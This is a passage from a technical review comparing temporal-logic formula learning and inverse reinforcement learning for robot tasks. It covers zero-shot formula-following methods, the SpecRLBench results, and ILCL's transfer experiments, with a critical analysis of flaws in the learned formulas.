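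Clocks also increase the number of states. The timed automaton in Xu and Topcu's main example has four states and two clocks that each run from 0 to 40, so there are up to 4 × 41 × 41 = 6,724 combinations of automaton state and clock values for each state of the robot, although many of them never occur.

Adding two Markov rewards creates no new states, but a reward for visiting all ten rooms needs the same 1,024 combinations as the formula.

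## Can an agent satisfy a formula in a new setting without further training?

An agent that has inferred a formula or built one by combining others still needs a policy that satisfies it. Learning that policy by trial and error may take millions of steps, so several systems train the agent in advance on many different formulas. A user can later supply a new formula, and the agent can act on it immediately.

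### Rewriting the formula after every step

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, trained a single policy with two inputs: what the agent currently observes, and the part of the formula it still has to satisfy. A rewriting procedure called progression keeps the second input up to date. It takes the formula and the label of the current state, and returns the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. The rule for "until" is

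prog(A until B) = prog(B) or (prog(A) and (A until B))

"A until B" holds if B holds now, or if A holds now and "A until B" holds from the next step on. A single proposition progresses to "true" if it is in the current label and to "false" otherwise.

Suppose a robot must avoid lava until it reaches a charger and must then get to the exit. The formula is "not lava until (charger and eventually exit)". One successful run might go like this:

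| Tile just entered | Formula that remains |
|---|---|
| Bare floor | Not lava until (charger and eventually exit) |
| Charger | Eventually exit |
| Lava | Eventually exit |
| Exit | True |

On bare floor, "charger" is false and "not lava" is true, so the rule returns the original formula. At the charger, it returns "eventually exit, or the original formula". Every run that satisfies the original formula also reaches the exit, so the software shortens the result to "eventually exit", and lava no longer matters. If the robot had stepped on lava before charging, both halves of the rule would have been false, making the remaining formula false.

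The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false, and 0 otherwise. The remaining formula, the part still to be satisfied, serves as memory in place of an automaton state. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula achieves as much reward as an optimal policy that remembers the whole run.

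Every training episode uses a randomly generated formula. In the best version, a neural network takes the formula as a tree of operators and propositions, so it can also process formulas that did not appear in training. One of the two formula generators can produce over 970 million different tasks, so most formulas in a test are new to the agent.

The agent sees the whole remaining formula because an early choice can rule out a later one. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the example of two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also contains a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent that sees only its next goal, blue, picks the right room half the time, while one that sees the whole formula can always pick correctly.

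The test environment was a 7-by-7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. The agent had to reach some letters in order while avoiding others. On formulas from the training generator, its average reward was 0.97 out of a possible 1. This rose slightly to 0.99 for longer sequences but fell to 0.64 when the agent had to complete more sequences in parallel. An agent that saw only which letters would advance or break the formula scored 0.82, 0.41 and 0.32 on the same three tests.

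### Reusing skills from earlier formulas

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) cuts learned policies into reusable skills. The robot first learns to satisfy a set of training formulas, each represented as a reward machine. In each machine state, the robot follows one sub-policy until the machine changes state. The algorithm then runs every sub-policy from every square of the map and records which transition it produces. Each resulting skill has a condition that holds while it runs, a condition that holds when it ends, and a probability of ending that way from each square.

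Given a new formula, the algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It builds the formula's reward machine.
2. It deletes every transition that no stored skill can safely produce.
3. It finds the remaining paths to completion and runs the skill most likely to produce the next transition on one of them.
4. If the machine does not advance, it tries another skill, and it gives up when none is left.

For example, suppose a robot has learned "eventually axe" and "eventually wood", and the new task is "eventually (axe and eventually wood)", meaning an axe first, then wood. The reward machine checks for an axe and then for wood, and nothing the robot touches on the way can violate the formula. The robot runs its axe skill, then its wood skill.

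If the task is instead "not wood until axe, and eventually wood", the robot must not touch wood while it is looking for an axe. While the axe skill runs, it guarantees only that the robot has not reached an axe yet, so the route may cross wood. The algorithm therefore rejects the skill, and the robot does not start, even if the map contains a safe route.

If the robot had trained on this stricter formula, it would have learned to reach an axe without touching wood and could have used that skill for both tasks. Training on strict formulas can therefore produce more reusable skills, although the robot may take unnecessary detours on easier tasks.

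In the main experiment, the robot trained on 50 formulas in a simulated 19-by-19 grid and then completed over 90% of 500 new ones. It never made a move that left a formula impossible to satisfy. However, 300 of the 500 formulas contained no rule that a wrong move could permanently break, and both LTL-Transfer and LTL2Action completed nearly all of those. On the other 200, LTL2Action broke formulas about as often as an agent that moved at random. Liu and colleagues had trained it on the same 50 formulas, far fewer than in its original experiments.

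They also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household of 25 grid cells. The robot learned two tasks in simulation: reaching the book before visiting desk A, and reaching the juice before visiting desk B. It could then carry out eight new tasks that involved delivering the book and the juice to various desks in different orders.

The robot aborted two other tasks, as the researchers expected. One required it to reach the book, desk A, the juice and desk B in that order, without reaching any of them early. The robot had a skill for reaching the book while avoiding desk A, but that skill did not guarantee that it would also avoid the juice and desk B.

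### Choosing a route through the automaton

LTL2Action cannot learn tasks that never finish, such as "always eventually charger", because progression never turns them into "true". *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead translates the formula into an automaton and lists the paths that lead to a loop with an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of things to reach and avoid. For the formula with the charger and the exit, the agent must reach a charger while avoiding lava, then reach the exit with nothing to avoid.

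The agent trains on random sequences of this kind and learns a value function, which estimates how well it would do on a given sequence from its current state. When a formula can be satisfied in several ways, the agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value. If the task is "reach green or yellow, and never touch blue", and blue regions lie in front of green, the agent can head for yellow.

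On 16 complex formulas in three simulated domains, DeepLTL succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time, and LTL2Action between 7% and 100%. Jackermeier and Abate deliberately discount every step in DeepLTL, so the agent may finish sooner but with a slightly lower chance of success.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduced a simpler method, GenZ-LTL. Its policy receives only what it must currently reach and avoid, so it has fewer kinds of input to learn. GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint. But a policy given only one subgoal at a time has no way to choose between the two locking rooms.

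Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, tested this weakness in a world of coloured zones where all the green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that required planning ahead, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49% to 65% of the time. Their method, StructLTL, whose policy also takes later subgoals into account, succeeded 92% to 94% of the time. On five other tasks in the same world, both methods succeeded 92% to 100% of the time.

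StructLTL also writes each subgoal as a short logical condition. For example, suppose the automaton advances on any of four labels: *a* alone, *a* with *b*, *a* with *d*, or all three. DeepLTL gives the policy a list of the four labels, while StructLTL gives it "*a* and not *c*". Writing subgoals this way helps the agent handle new combinations of familiar propositions. In a simulated warehouse, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on conditions that joined at most two propositions and tested them on conditions that joined three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL and 45% to 77% for a simplified GenZ-LTL.

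### Scores on a shared benchmark

Each of these groups chose its own tasks, so their results are hard to compare. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared benchmark with 19 variants of three environments: a grid of letters, a robot that moves among coloured zones, and a robot arm that reaches for coloured regions. The variants differ in the robot's body, its sensors, how far it can see, whether the zones move, and how many robots take part. For the arm, a formula can constrain the gripper alone or the rest of the arm as well.

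They compared LTL2Action, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and two other methods. GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a series of goals, and RAD-embeddings gives the policy a learned summary of the automaton. They trained each method for 15 million steps.

A familiar formula, drawn from the training distribution, might require the agent to avoid *a* and *b* until it reaches *c*, then avoid *d* and *e* until it reaches *f*. New formulas were longer, and one required the agent to avoid *b* until it reached *c* or *d*, avoid *e* until *f*, visit *g*, avoid *h* until *i*, and finish at *l*. The table gives success rates on familiar formulas, then on new ones.

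| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59%, 1% | 58%, 4% | 37%, 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76%, 66% | 85%, 63% | 90%, 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91%, 79% | 92%, 69% | 96%, 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83%, 70% | 84%, 71% | 98%, 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98%, 94% | 98%, 96% | 100%, 100% |

LTL2Action did well on longer avoidance tasks in its original tests, but it failed almost completely on these new formulas. On the letter grid, it violated the formula in 23% of runs and ran out of time in nearly all the rest. An agent that handles longer versions of its training tasks may still fail on formulas with a different structure.

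GenZ-LTL's lead warrants some caution. The same four researchers developed both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, and they left StructLTL out of the comparison. They also describe nothing in the environments like the locking doors or the disappearing zones, where seeing one subgoal at a time is a handicap.

Tasks that never finish caused more violations. One kind required the robot to keep returning to two coloured zones without touching zones of the other two colours. GCRL-LTL broke the rules in 46% of these runs, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Guo and colleagues also found that success fell as they added subgoals and things to avoid. Even GenZ-LTL completed fewer tasks under stricter safety rules, although it rarely broke them.

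Success rates also fell when the environment was harder to control or observe. They were lower for a wheeled car than for a simple robot that turns and slides, and lowest for a four-legged robot. The tasks were also harder when a camera replaced the distance sensors or when the zones moved.

### New formulas, new layouts and new dynamics

All five experimental studies tested new formulas, but they differed in how much of the environment they changed between training and testing:

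| Study | Layout during the test |
|---|---|
| Vaezipoor and colleagues | New random positions in every episode |
| Liu and colleagues | The maps used in training |
| Jackermeier and Abate | New random positions in the letter grid and coloured zones |
| Jackermeier and colleagues | In the warehouse, fixed regions with objects in random positions |
| Guo and colleagues | New random positions in the letter grid and coloured zones |

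LTL-Transfer's skills choose actions by the robot's location and rely on probabilities measured on one map, so its success rate measures only how well it handles new formulas on that map. If somebody moves an object, such as an axe, the robot has to measure the probabilities again and may have to relearn the skills.

The random layouts do test transfer. There are about 10³⁴ ways to place 12 pairs of letters on 49 squares, so an agent almost never meets the same arrangement twice. But the training and test layouts come from the same random process, with the same kinds of objects on the same size of grid, so an agent that handles moved letters may still fail on a larger grid or with new walls.

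None of these studies reports training a policy under one set of dynamics and running it under another. SpecRLBench includes three robot bodies, but Guo and colleagues report no test of a policy trained on one body and used to control another. The four-legged robot needs torques for its leg joints, whereas a policy for the simple robot outputs only a turn and a forward or backward movement.

Their test with several robots comes closest to a change of environment. They trained each policy on a single robot, then used it for every robot in a group while a central program tracked progress on the joint task. Depending on the type of task, GenZ-LTL completed 69% to 80% of the runs and DeepLTL completed 51% to 63%. However, the simulation ignored collisions, so the robots could not block one another.

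The blocked-door example shows why dynamics are a separate problem. Suppose an agent has trained on many formulas with the left door open, and its task is now "eventually G". The left door is now blocked, but the agent's sensors don't show this. Each push leaves the agent in S with the same formula remaining, so its policy receives the same inputs and chooses left with the same probability. If that probability is 99.9%, the agent will take 1,000 attempts on average to try the right-hand door.

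The formula is still correct, but the policy was made for the old environment, just as GAIL's copied policy was made for the undamaged ant. DeepLTL's value function would also still rate the route through the left door by how well it worked in training. Training with randomly blocked doors might help if the agent could see which doors were blocked or remember its failed attempts.

### Formulas written by people

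In all of these studies, people wrote the formulas or the programs that generated them. The experiments test whether an agent can execute a given formula, but not whether a robot could infer one from demonstrations and then execute it somewhere new. LTL-Transfer comes closest to testing this, since Liu and colleagues drew their tasks from a distribution that Shah and colleagues had proposed for learning from demonstrations, but they did not infer any of the formulas.

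Inferred formulas may be harder to execute than these tests suggest, because they can contain unintended bans such as "never the corner". More bans made the SpecRLBench tasks harder. Extra bans would also leave LTL-Transfer with fewer usable skills. Under the corner ban, for example, a skill for reaching the charger is safe only if it also guarantees avoiding the corner.

An agent's success rate at satisfying a given formula does not measure whether the formula is correct. Suppose a learner infers the right formula 80% of the time and an agent satisfies whatever formula it receives 96% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent and a wrong formula always leads to the wrong behaviour, the agent does what the demonstrator wanted about 77% of the time.

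The inferred formula must also use only propositions that the agent was trained on. Guo and colleagues list adapting to unseen propositions as an underexplored problem. Their simulator supplies correct labels at every step, so the scores do not reflect the detector errors a robot would face in a real building.

### Retraining on a learned reward

Researchers who test rewards from inverse reinforcement learning usually train a new policy on them in the changed environment, as Fu and colleagues did. This takes more trial and error, but it lets the agent discover behaviour it did not need under the old dynamics. The damaged ant, for example, found a new gait that training a fixed policy only on intact ants would not have encouraged.

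The success rates in SpecRLBench and the returns in the AIRL experiments therefore measure different abilities, so comparing them would not show whether formulas or rewards transfer better. Formulas do not always come with an already trained policy either. Ground-Compose-Reinforce, for example, trains a new policy for each reward machine.

An agent can sometimes optimize a new reward without retraining too. The Boolean task algebra lets an agent act immediately on new combinations of goals, as long as the dynamics stay the same. A designer could also train one policy on many reward functions and give it the current reward as an input. This would be fairly easy for a reward like the one learned from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which is a list of weights on road features. It would be harder for a reward stored in a neural network, because the policy would need a compact description of what the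 network computes. A formula is already compact, so it is a convenient input for a policy that has to handle many tasks.

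## What do direct comparisons of the two approaches show?

A fair test would give a formula learner and a reward learner the same demonstrations, features and background knowledge, then change the environment and train a new policy on what each had learned. Guo and colleagues compared formula-following methods only with one another. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) came closer in *ILCL*, which compared a method that infers temporal formulas with five that learn numerical constraints or rewards, and trained new policies in environments absent from the demonstrations.

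In inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL), the robot starts with a numerical reward for its task, such as one for getting close to a goal. It uses demonstrations to infer a rule about how to get there, such as "avoid blue until green".

### A game between a formula and a policy

ILCL alternates between two kinds of training:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to earn as much task reward as possible while obeying the current formula.
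2. A search looks for a new formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the policies' runs violate, including runs from earlier rounds.

Cho and colleagues reason that if a policy earns its reward in a way the demonstrators avoided, the demonstrators were probably following a rule that the policy broke. The next formula rules out that policy's runs, so the next policy has to find another way to earn the reward. At the end, Cho and colleagues keep the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrators in the states they visited.

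The search uses a genetic algorithm that represents each formula as a tree of operators and inequalities, such as "the distance to the nearest red region is above 0.2". It scores the formulas, deducting points for length, then keeps the best ones, swaps branches between them, and makes random changes. A separate optimiser chooses the numerical thresholds for each formula, a step that Cho and colleagues take from an earlier imitation method based on signal temporal logic.

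If the state contains k numbers, there are 6k + 8k² simple formulas to start from, or 860 for ten numbers and 4,004 for 22. To save time, Cho and colleagues started the search from a selected subset of the state's numbers.

To train a policy under a formula, ILCL adds an automaton to the robot's state, as in the product MDP. It then subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step:

training reward = task reward − λ × violation cost

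The violation penalty is zero if the run satisfies the formula. Otherwise, it is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the size of the violation, and the algorithm spreads the total evenly over the steps of the run. The weight on this penalty, λ, rises during training as long as violations stay above a small threshold.

The formula does become a numerical penalty, but training finds a new size for that penalty, λ, in each environment. In the missing-charger example, ILCL would have raised the lava penalty that had become too small.

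### Which mistakes the game avoids

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method compares demonstrators with an agent that acts at random, while ILCL compares them with an agent that pursues the same reward. The two methods therefore infer false rules from different coincidences in the demonstrations.

In the room where a wall made one corner a detour, the comparison with a random agent favoured a ban on the corner. A reward-seeking agent would avoid the corner anyway to save time. The ban would lengthen the formula without rejecting any of that agent's runs, so ILCL would have no basis for adding it.

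However, the opposite mistake, leaving out a rule the robot needs, becomes more likely. Suppose the room contains lava well away from the direct route to the goal. Neither the demonstrators nor the reward-seeking agent touches it, so "never lava" also rejects no runs and ILCL leaves it out. If someone then moves the goal to the far side of the lava, the robot may walk straight through it. A learner that compared the demonstrations with random actions would probably have inferred the ban.

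(Both cases follow from ILCL's scoring rule. Cho and colleagues did not test them.)

### The tasks and the changes

Cho and colleagues used four simulated tasks, two of which share an environment:

| Task | Rule to infer | Demonstrations | What changed at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Number, size and position of the regions; a workspace 1.5 times as large |
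| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | The same |
| Wiping | Press a roller firmly on the ground between two points, and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | A wavy surface |
| Peg insertion | Keep a thin peg in contact with the hole and the gripper while tilting it in | 100 | The hole tilted by 45° or 90° in either direction, instead of at most 10° |

The navigation robot's state includes the distance and direction to the nearest region of each colour, so a formula about those distances keeps its meaning when the regions move.

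Three of the five baselines, ICRL, TCL and MTICL, learn a numerical constraint that assigns a cost to each state and action, regardless of what happened earlier. The other two are forms of inverse reinforcement learning that divide a task into stages. Option-GAIL extends GAIL, and Hier-AIRL extends AIRL, the method that separates a reward from its shaping.

Every method had to retrain in each new environment, using the constraint or reward it had learned. The experiment therefore tests whether the learned objectives transfer and does not measure zero-shot execution.

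For peg insertion, Cho and colleagues learned five formulas and trained a policy for each one in four new environments. They ran each of the 20 policies 1,000 times. The 20,000 runs measure those policies precisely, but an error in any one formula would affect 4,000 of them.

### How often the policies broke the true rule

A run counts as a violation if it breaks the true rule at any step. In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its highest rate was 32.5%, on Navigation 1. Cho and colleagues describe this as 50.4% lower than the rate for Hier-AIRL, the best baseline there. Hier-AIRL's rate was therefore about 66% if they mean a relative difference, or about 83% if they mean percentage points.

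In the new environments, ILCL again had the lowest violation rates. Every baseline broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except Hier-AIRL on the wiping task. In that task, Hier-AIRL's roller often got stuck at the starting point and earned little reward. This probably explains its low violation rate, because a roller that never leaves the start zone satisfies the published formula, however hard it presses. A violation rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the robot completed the task.

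High rewards can also be misleading. Cho and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the demonstrators scored 1, and some baselines scored above 1 because they ignored the rule and took a route with a higher reward.

ILCL's weakest reported result in a new environment was on peg insertion, where 63.3% of its runs broke the true rule. Cho and colleagues point out that most of these violations were small and that the yes-or-no measure counts a brief violation the same as a complete failure. They also blame the penalty λ, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so a policy can still break the rule when doing so earns a higher reward.

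Longer runs probably also raised the violation rates. In the new environments, navigation runs lasted 50 steps instead of 25, and peg runs lasted 60 instead of 30. If the risk of a violation is the same at every step, a policy that breaks the rule in 32.5% of 25-step runs will break it in about 54% of 50-step runs, even if nothing else about the environment changes.

### How much of the error lies in the formula?

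Cho and colleagues also published an example of a learned formula for each task. They trained policies on these formulas in new environments and collected 1,000 runs for each:

| Task | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward (demonstrators = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg insertion | 11.2% | 0.95 |

These rates are much better than 63.3%, but they include only runs that obeyed the learned formula, so they measure how closely the formula matches the true rule.

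Combining the two peg results gives a rough idea of where the errors came from. If the example is typical, 11.2% of the runs that obey a learned formula still break the true rule. For 63.3% of all runs to break the true rule, at least 59% must have disobeyed the learned formula. In that case, the formula was mostly right and most of the errors came from the new training.

A policy trained under the true formula, with all of its runs counted, could have served as a control for this, like Fu and colleagues' policy trained on the true reward. Cho and colleagues list a 0% violation rate for the true formulas, but that figure also covers only runs that obeyed the formula, so it had to be 0%.

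The peg formula supports the idea that the inference went well. It is looser than the true formula in only two places: it allows a tilt of 34.68° where the true formula requires 34.88°, and a gap of 0.0055 between peg and jaw where the true limit is 0.0053. A run that satisfies it can therefore break the true rule only by these small margins. It also adds an unintended condition, like the ban on the corner, by limiting the tilt to 39.44° at one moment, but this seems to have done little harm here.

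### A formula that depends on where the robot starts

The learned formula for Navigation 2 has a more serious flaw. The true rule is to visit red, then green, then blue. Leaving out the thresholds, ILCL's formula is

((eventually blue) until green) until red

This usually works, even though the colours seem to be in the wrong order. Suppose the robot starts outside red. The condition in the outer brackets must hold at every step until the robot reaches red. So at the last step before red, the robot must still have a visit to green ahead of it, and a visit to blue must remain ahead of it until it gets to green. The robot therefore goes to red, then green, then blue.

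If the robot starts inside red, the formula is already satisfied, because "A until B" requires A only at the steps before B, and there are none. The robot can then skip green and blue.

| Run | True rule | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| Starts outside, then red, green, blue | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Starts outside, then red, blue, green | Violated | Violated |
| Starts outside, then green, red, blue | Violated | Violated |
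| Starts in red, then green, blue | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Starts in red and visits nothing else | Violated | Satisfied |

The table follows from the definition of "until" and assumes that the robot needs at least two steps to get from one region to another. Cho and colleagues do not discuss this case. They describe the learned formulas as similar to the true ones despite differences in syntax.

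The flaw may account for many of the 18.5% of runs that obeyed the formula but broke the true rule. The learned thresholds differ from the true ones by only 0.001, so a run that visited all three regions in order could violate the true rule by at most 0.001. Cho and colleagues report an average violation of 0.035 over all runs, or about 0.19 over only the runs with a violation. If they measured violations in the same units of distance as the thresholds, many of these robots must have missed a region by a wide margin.

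A change of layout could make this flaw more common. If demonstrators rarely start in a red region, the training data contain little evidence against the formula. But in a new environment with more or larger red regions, more of the random starting positions fall inside one.

The formula for Navigation 1 has a similar gap. It bans red for the whole run and blue until the robot reaches green, but both bans are part of the "until" condition, so neither applies if the robot starts in green. The true rule still forbids red in that case. The gap rarely mattered in the test, since only 1.3% of runs broke the true rule, and by about 0.002 on average.

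Once somebody notices either flaw, they could fix it with a one-line change to the formula, which would be much harder with a reward stored in a neural network. But to notice the flaw, they would have to check starting positions that the demonstrations may not have included, and they could easily miss it in a quick reading of the formula.

### What each method received

ILCL had an important advantage over the reward learners because it received the true task reward in both the old and the new environments and only had to infer the rule. Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL had to learn the goal and the rule together from the same demonstrations. Cho and colleagues gave them extra features related to the reward to make this easier, but the two methods still had to learn how much each feature mattered.

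The low rewards of these two methods show the effect. Hier-AIRL broke the wiping rule in 21% of its training runs, a smaller share than the other baselines, but it earned little reward even in training, so the changed surface alone does not explain why its roller got stuck.

The three constraint-learning baselines provide a closer comparison. MTICL uses the same kind of two-player game as ILCL. The main difference is that MTICL's constraint depends only on the current state and action, so it can't represent "avoid blue until green". It can ban blue for the whole run, which may forbid something the demonstrators did after reaching green, or it can allow blue from the start. MTICL's failure confirms that a rule about order requires memory. Cho and colleagues did not test the same game with a numerical constraint that also takes an automaton state as input. That test would show whether the logical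 form of the rule helps beyond providing memory.

Hier-AIRL has a limited form of memory because it tracks which stage of the task it is in. That may be why it was the best baseline on Navigation 1. Cho and colleagues do not specify whether its learned reward depended only on the state, a restriction that AIRL's transfer guarantee requires. Option-GAIL is based on a method for copying behaviour, so there was little reason to expect it to produce a reward that transfers.

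Cho and colleagues gave all the methods the same features for the rule, which they chose to suit the true constraint. The features therefore can't explain why ILCL did better than the constraint learners. But choosing them this way made the task easier than it would be for a robot that has to learn for itself that the distance to the nearest red region matters.

The high violation rates in the new environments are also weaker evidence about transfer than they seem, because most baselines had already failed to learn the rules in the training environments, much like GAN-GCL in the ant experiment. Testing whether a learned reward works less well in a new environment requires a reward that worked in the old one.

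### Peg insertion on a real robot

Cho and colleagues applied the peg rule learned in simulation to a real robot arm, with the hole tilted at 90°, 60° and −25°. The robot inserted the peg at all three angles and kept it in contact with the hole. None of the demonstrations came from these setups.

The robot still had to train a new policy in each environment. Training took four hours and up to 10,000 steps of real interaction, or about 33 minutes of movement at the controller's rate of five steps per second. A depth camera tracked printed markers on the gripper, the peg and the hole, which gave reliable values for the distances and angles in the formula. Cho and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no success rate. They did not run the baselines on the real robot.

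### Rules that explain a detour

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, also assumes that demonstrators try to reach a goal while minimising some quantity, such as path length, and following a rule. If they take a path longer than the goal alone requires, the rule must have made it necessary.

The learner selects the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations and plans the most efficient run that satisfies it. If that run is more efficient than the demonstration, the formula must be missing a requirement, since the demonstrator would otherwise have taken the more efficient path, so the learner tries another formula. It narrows the search with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any locally optimal solution to a constrained problem must satisfy. When demonstrators are not perfectly efficient, the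 learner rejects a formula only if the planned run is more efficient than the demonstration by more than some margin.

In one experiment, the environment limited what this method could learn. A robot had to go to a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a single demonstration on one floor plan, the learner inferred every part of the rule except that the coffee machine comes before the goal. The most efficient route on that floor plan passed the coffee machine before the goal anyway, so the demonstration would have looked the same without that requirement.

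The researchers then added a demonstration from a second floor plan, where the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. The learner first proposed a formula that allowed the three places in any order. It rejected that formula after finding a more efficient route in the second floor plan that went to the goal first, and then found the correct formula.

This is the same weakness as in the example where the lava was away from the direct route. A learner that looks for detours can't infer a rule that required no detour in training, even though the rule may matter in the next building.

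The method also ignores some coincidental features of the demonstrations. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to press a button on a tap, pick up a cup and take it to a customer. Both demonstrations also passed through a region irrelevant to the task. The learner left the region out of its formula because the shortest formula that explained the cost of the demonstrations did not need it. A learner that prefers strict formulas would have had a reason to include it.

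Chou and colleagues used the coffee formula to plan a path on a third floor plan, after specifying where the mug, coffee machine, goal and obstacles were. This tests transfer to a new layout, but with only one path. They also planned new paths for the arm and for a simulated drone, but changed only where the robot started or had to finish.

Chou and colleagues did not compare their formulas with learned rewards. Their baseline was TeLEx, another formula learner, which looks for thresholds that the demonstrations only just satisfy. In a toy problem, a demonstrator left the straight line to a goal to visit a region of unknown size. TeLEx returned different regions depending on where its search began, because several regions fit equally tightly. Chou and colleagues' method, which also accounts for why the demonstrator made the detour, recovered the whole true region.

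### When the user writes the formula

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, report that their method outperforms maximum causal entropy IRL in a study that used grid worlds and standard simulated control tasks. However, the user writes the formulas in their method, and the robot infers only a reward.

The user supplies a set of requirements and specifies which ones take priority. On a 6-by-6 grid, for example, the robot must keep off the red cells and should reach a brown cell within nine steps. The method scores each demonstration by how robustly it satisfies each requirement, with more weight on those that take priority. It then turns the scores into rewards for the cells of the grid:

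- A good demonstration gives a reward to every cell along its path, rising towards the end. If its overall score is 0.9 and it has nine steps, the first cell gets 0.1 and the last gets 0.9.
- A demonstration that breaks a safety requirement gives a negative reward, but only to the cells where the violation occurred.

The method ranks the demonstrations by score and adds up their rewards, giving more weight to the better ones. Bad demonstrations are still useful because they mark cells to avoid. Ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL has no separate task description for recognising bad demonstrations.

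The comparison shows that a robot can learn more from imperfect demonstrations if someone tells it the rules. The robot doesn't infer a formula, so the comparison doesn't test whether inferred formulas are better than inferred rewards.

Puranic and colleagues require only that an unseen map be the same size as the training map. But the reward described above is assigned to particular cells. If the brown cell moves to the opposite corner, the reward still guides the robot towards the old position, as a reward based on coordinates would. The user's formulas would apply to the changed map once someone specified the brown cell's new position, and the robot would then need new rewards that fit the formulas.

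### Four comparisons side by side

The table also includes the grid from which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed a charger, because they learned both a reward and a formula for tasks on it.

| Study | What changed | What each method received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | One charging tile removed | The reward learner received demonstrations and a fixed discount factor. The formula learner received demonstrations and a handwritten rule about lava and chargers. | The best path under the learned reward crossed lava. Nobody measured a robot following the formula in the changed grid. |
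| Cho and colleagues | Regions, workspace size, surface shape or hole angle | All methods received the same demonstrations and features for the rule. ILCL also received the task reward. The two reward learners received extra features instead. | ILCL broke the true rule least often, but still in 63.3% of peg runs. Baselines exceeded 85.9%, except Hier-AIRL on wiping. |
| Chou and colleagues | Floor plan | The formula learner received demonstrations from two floor plans and the positions of all objects. There was no reward learner. | The learner recovered the true formula and planned one path on a third floor plan. |
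| Puranic and colleagues | The method accepts a new map of the same size | Their method received demonstrations and handwritten formulas. The baseline was maximum causal entropy IRL. | They report better performance than the baseline, but no formula was inferred. |
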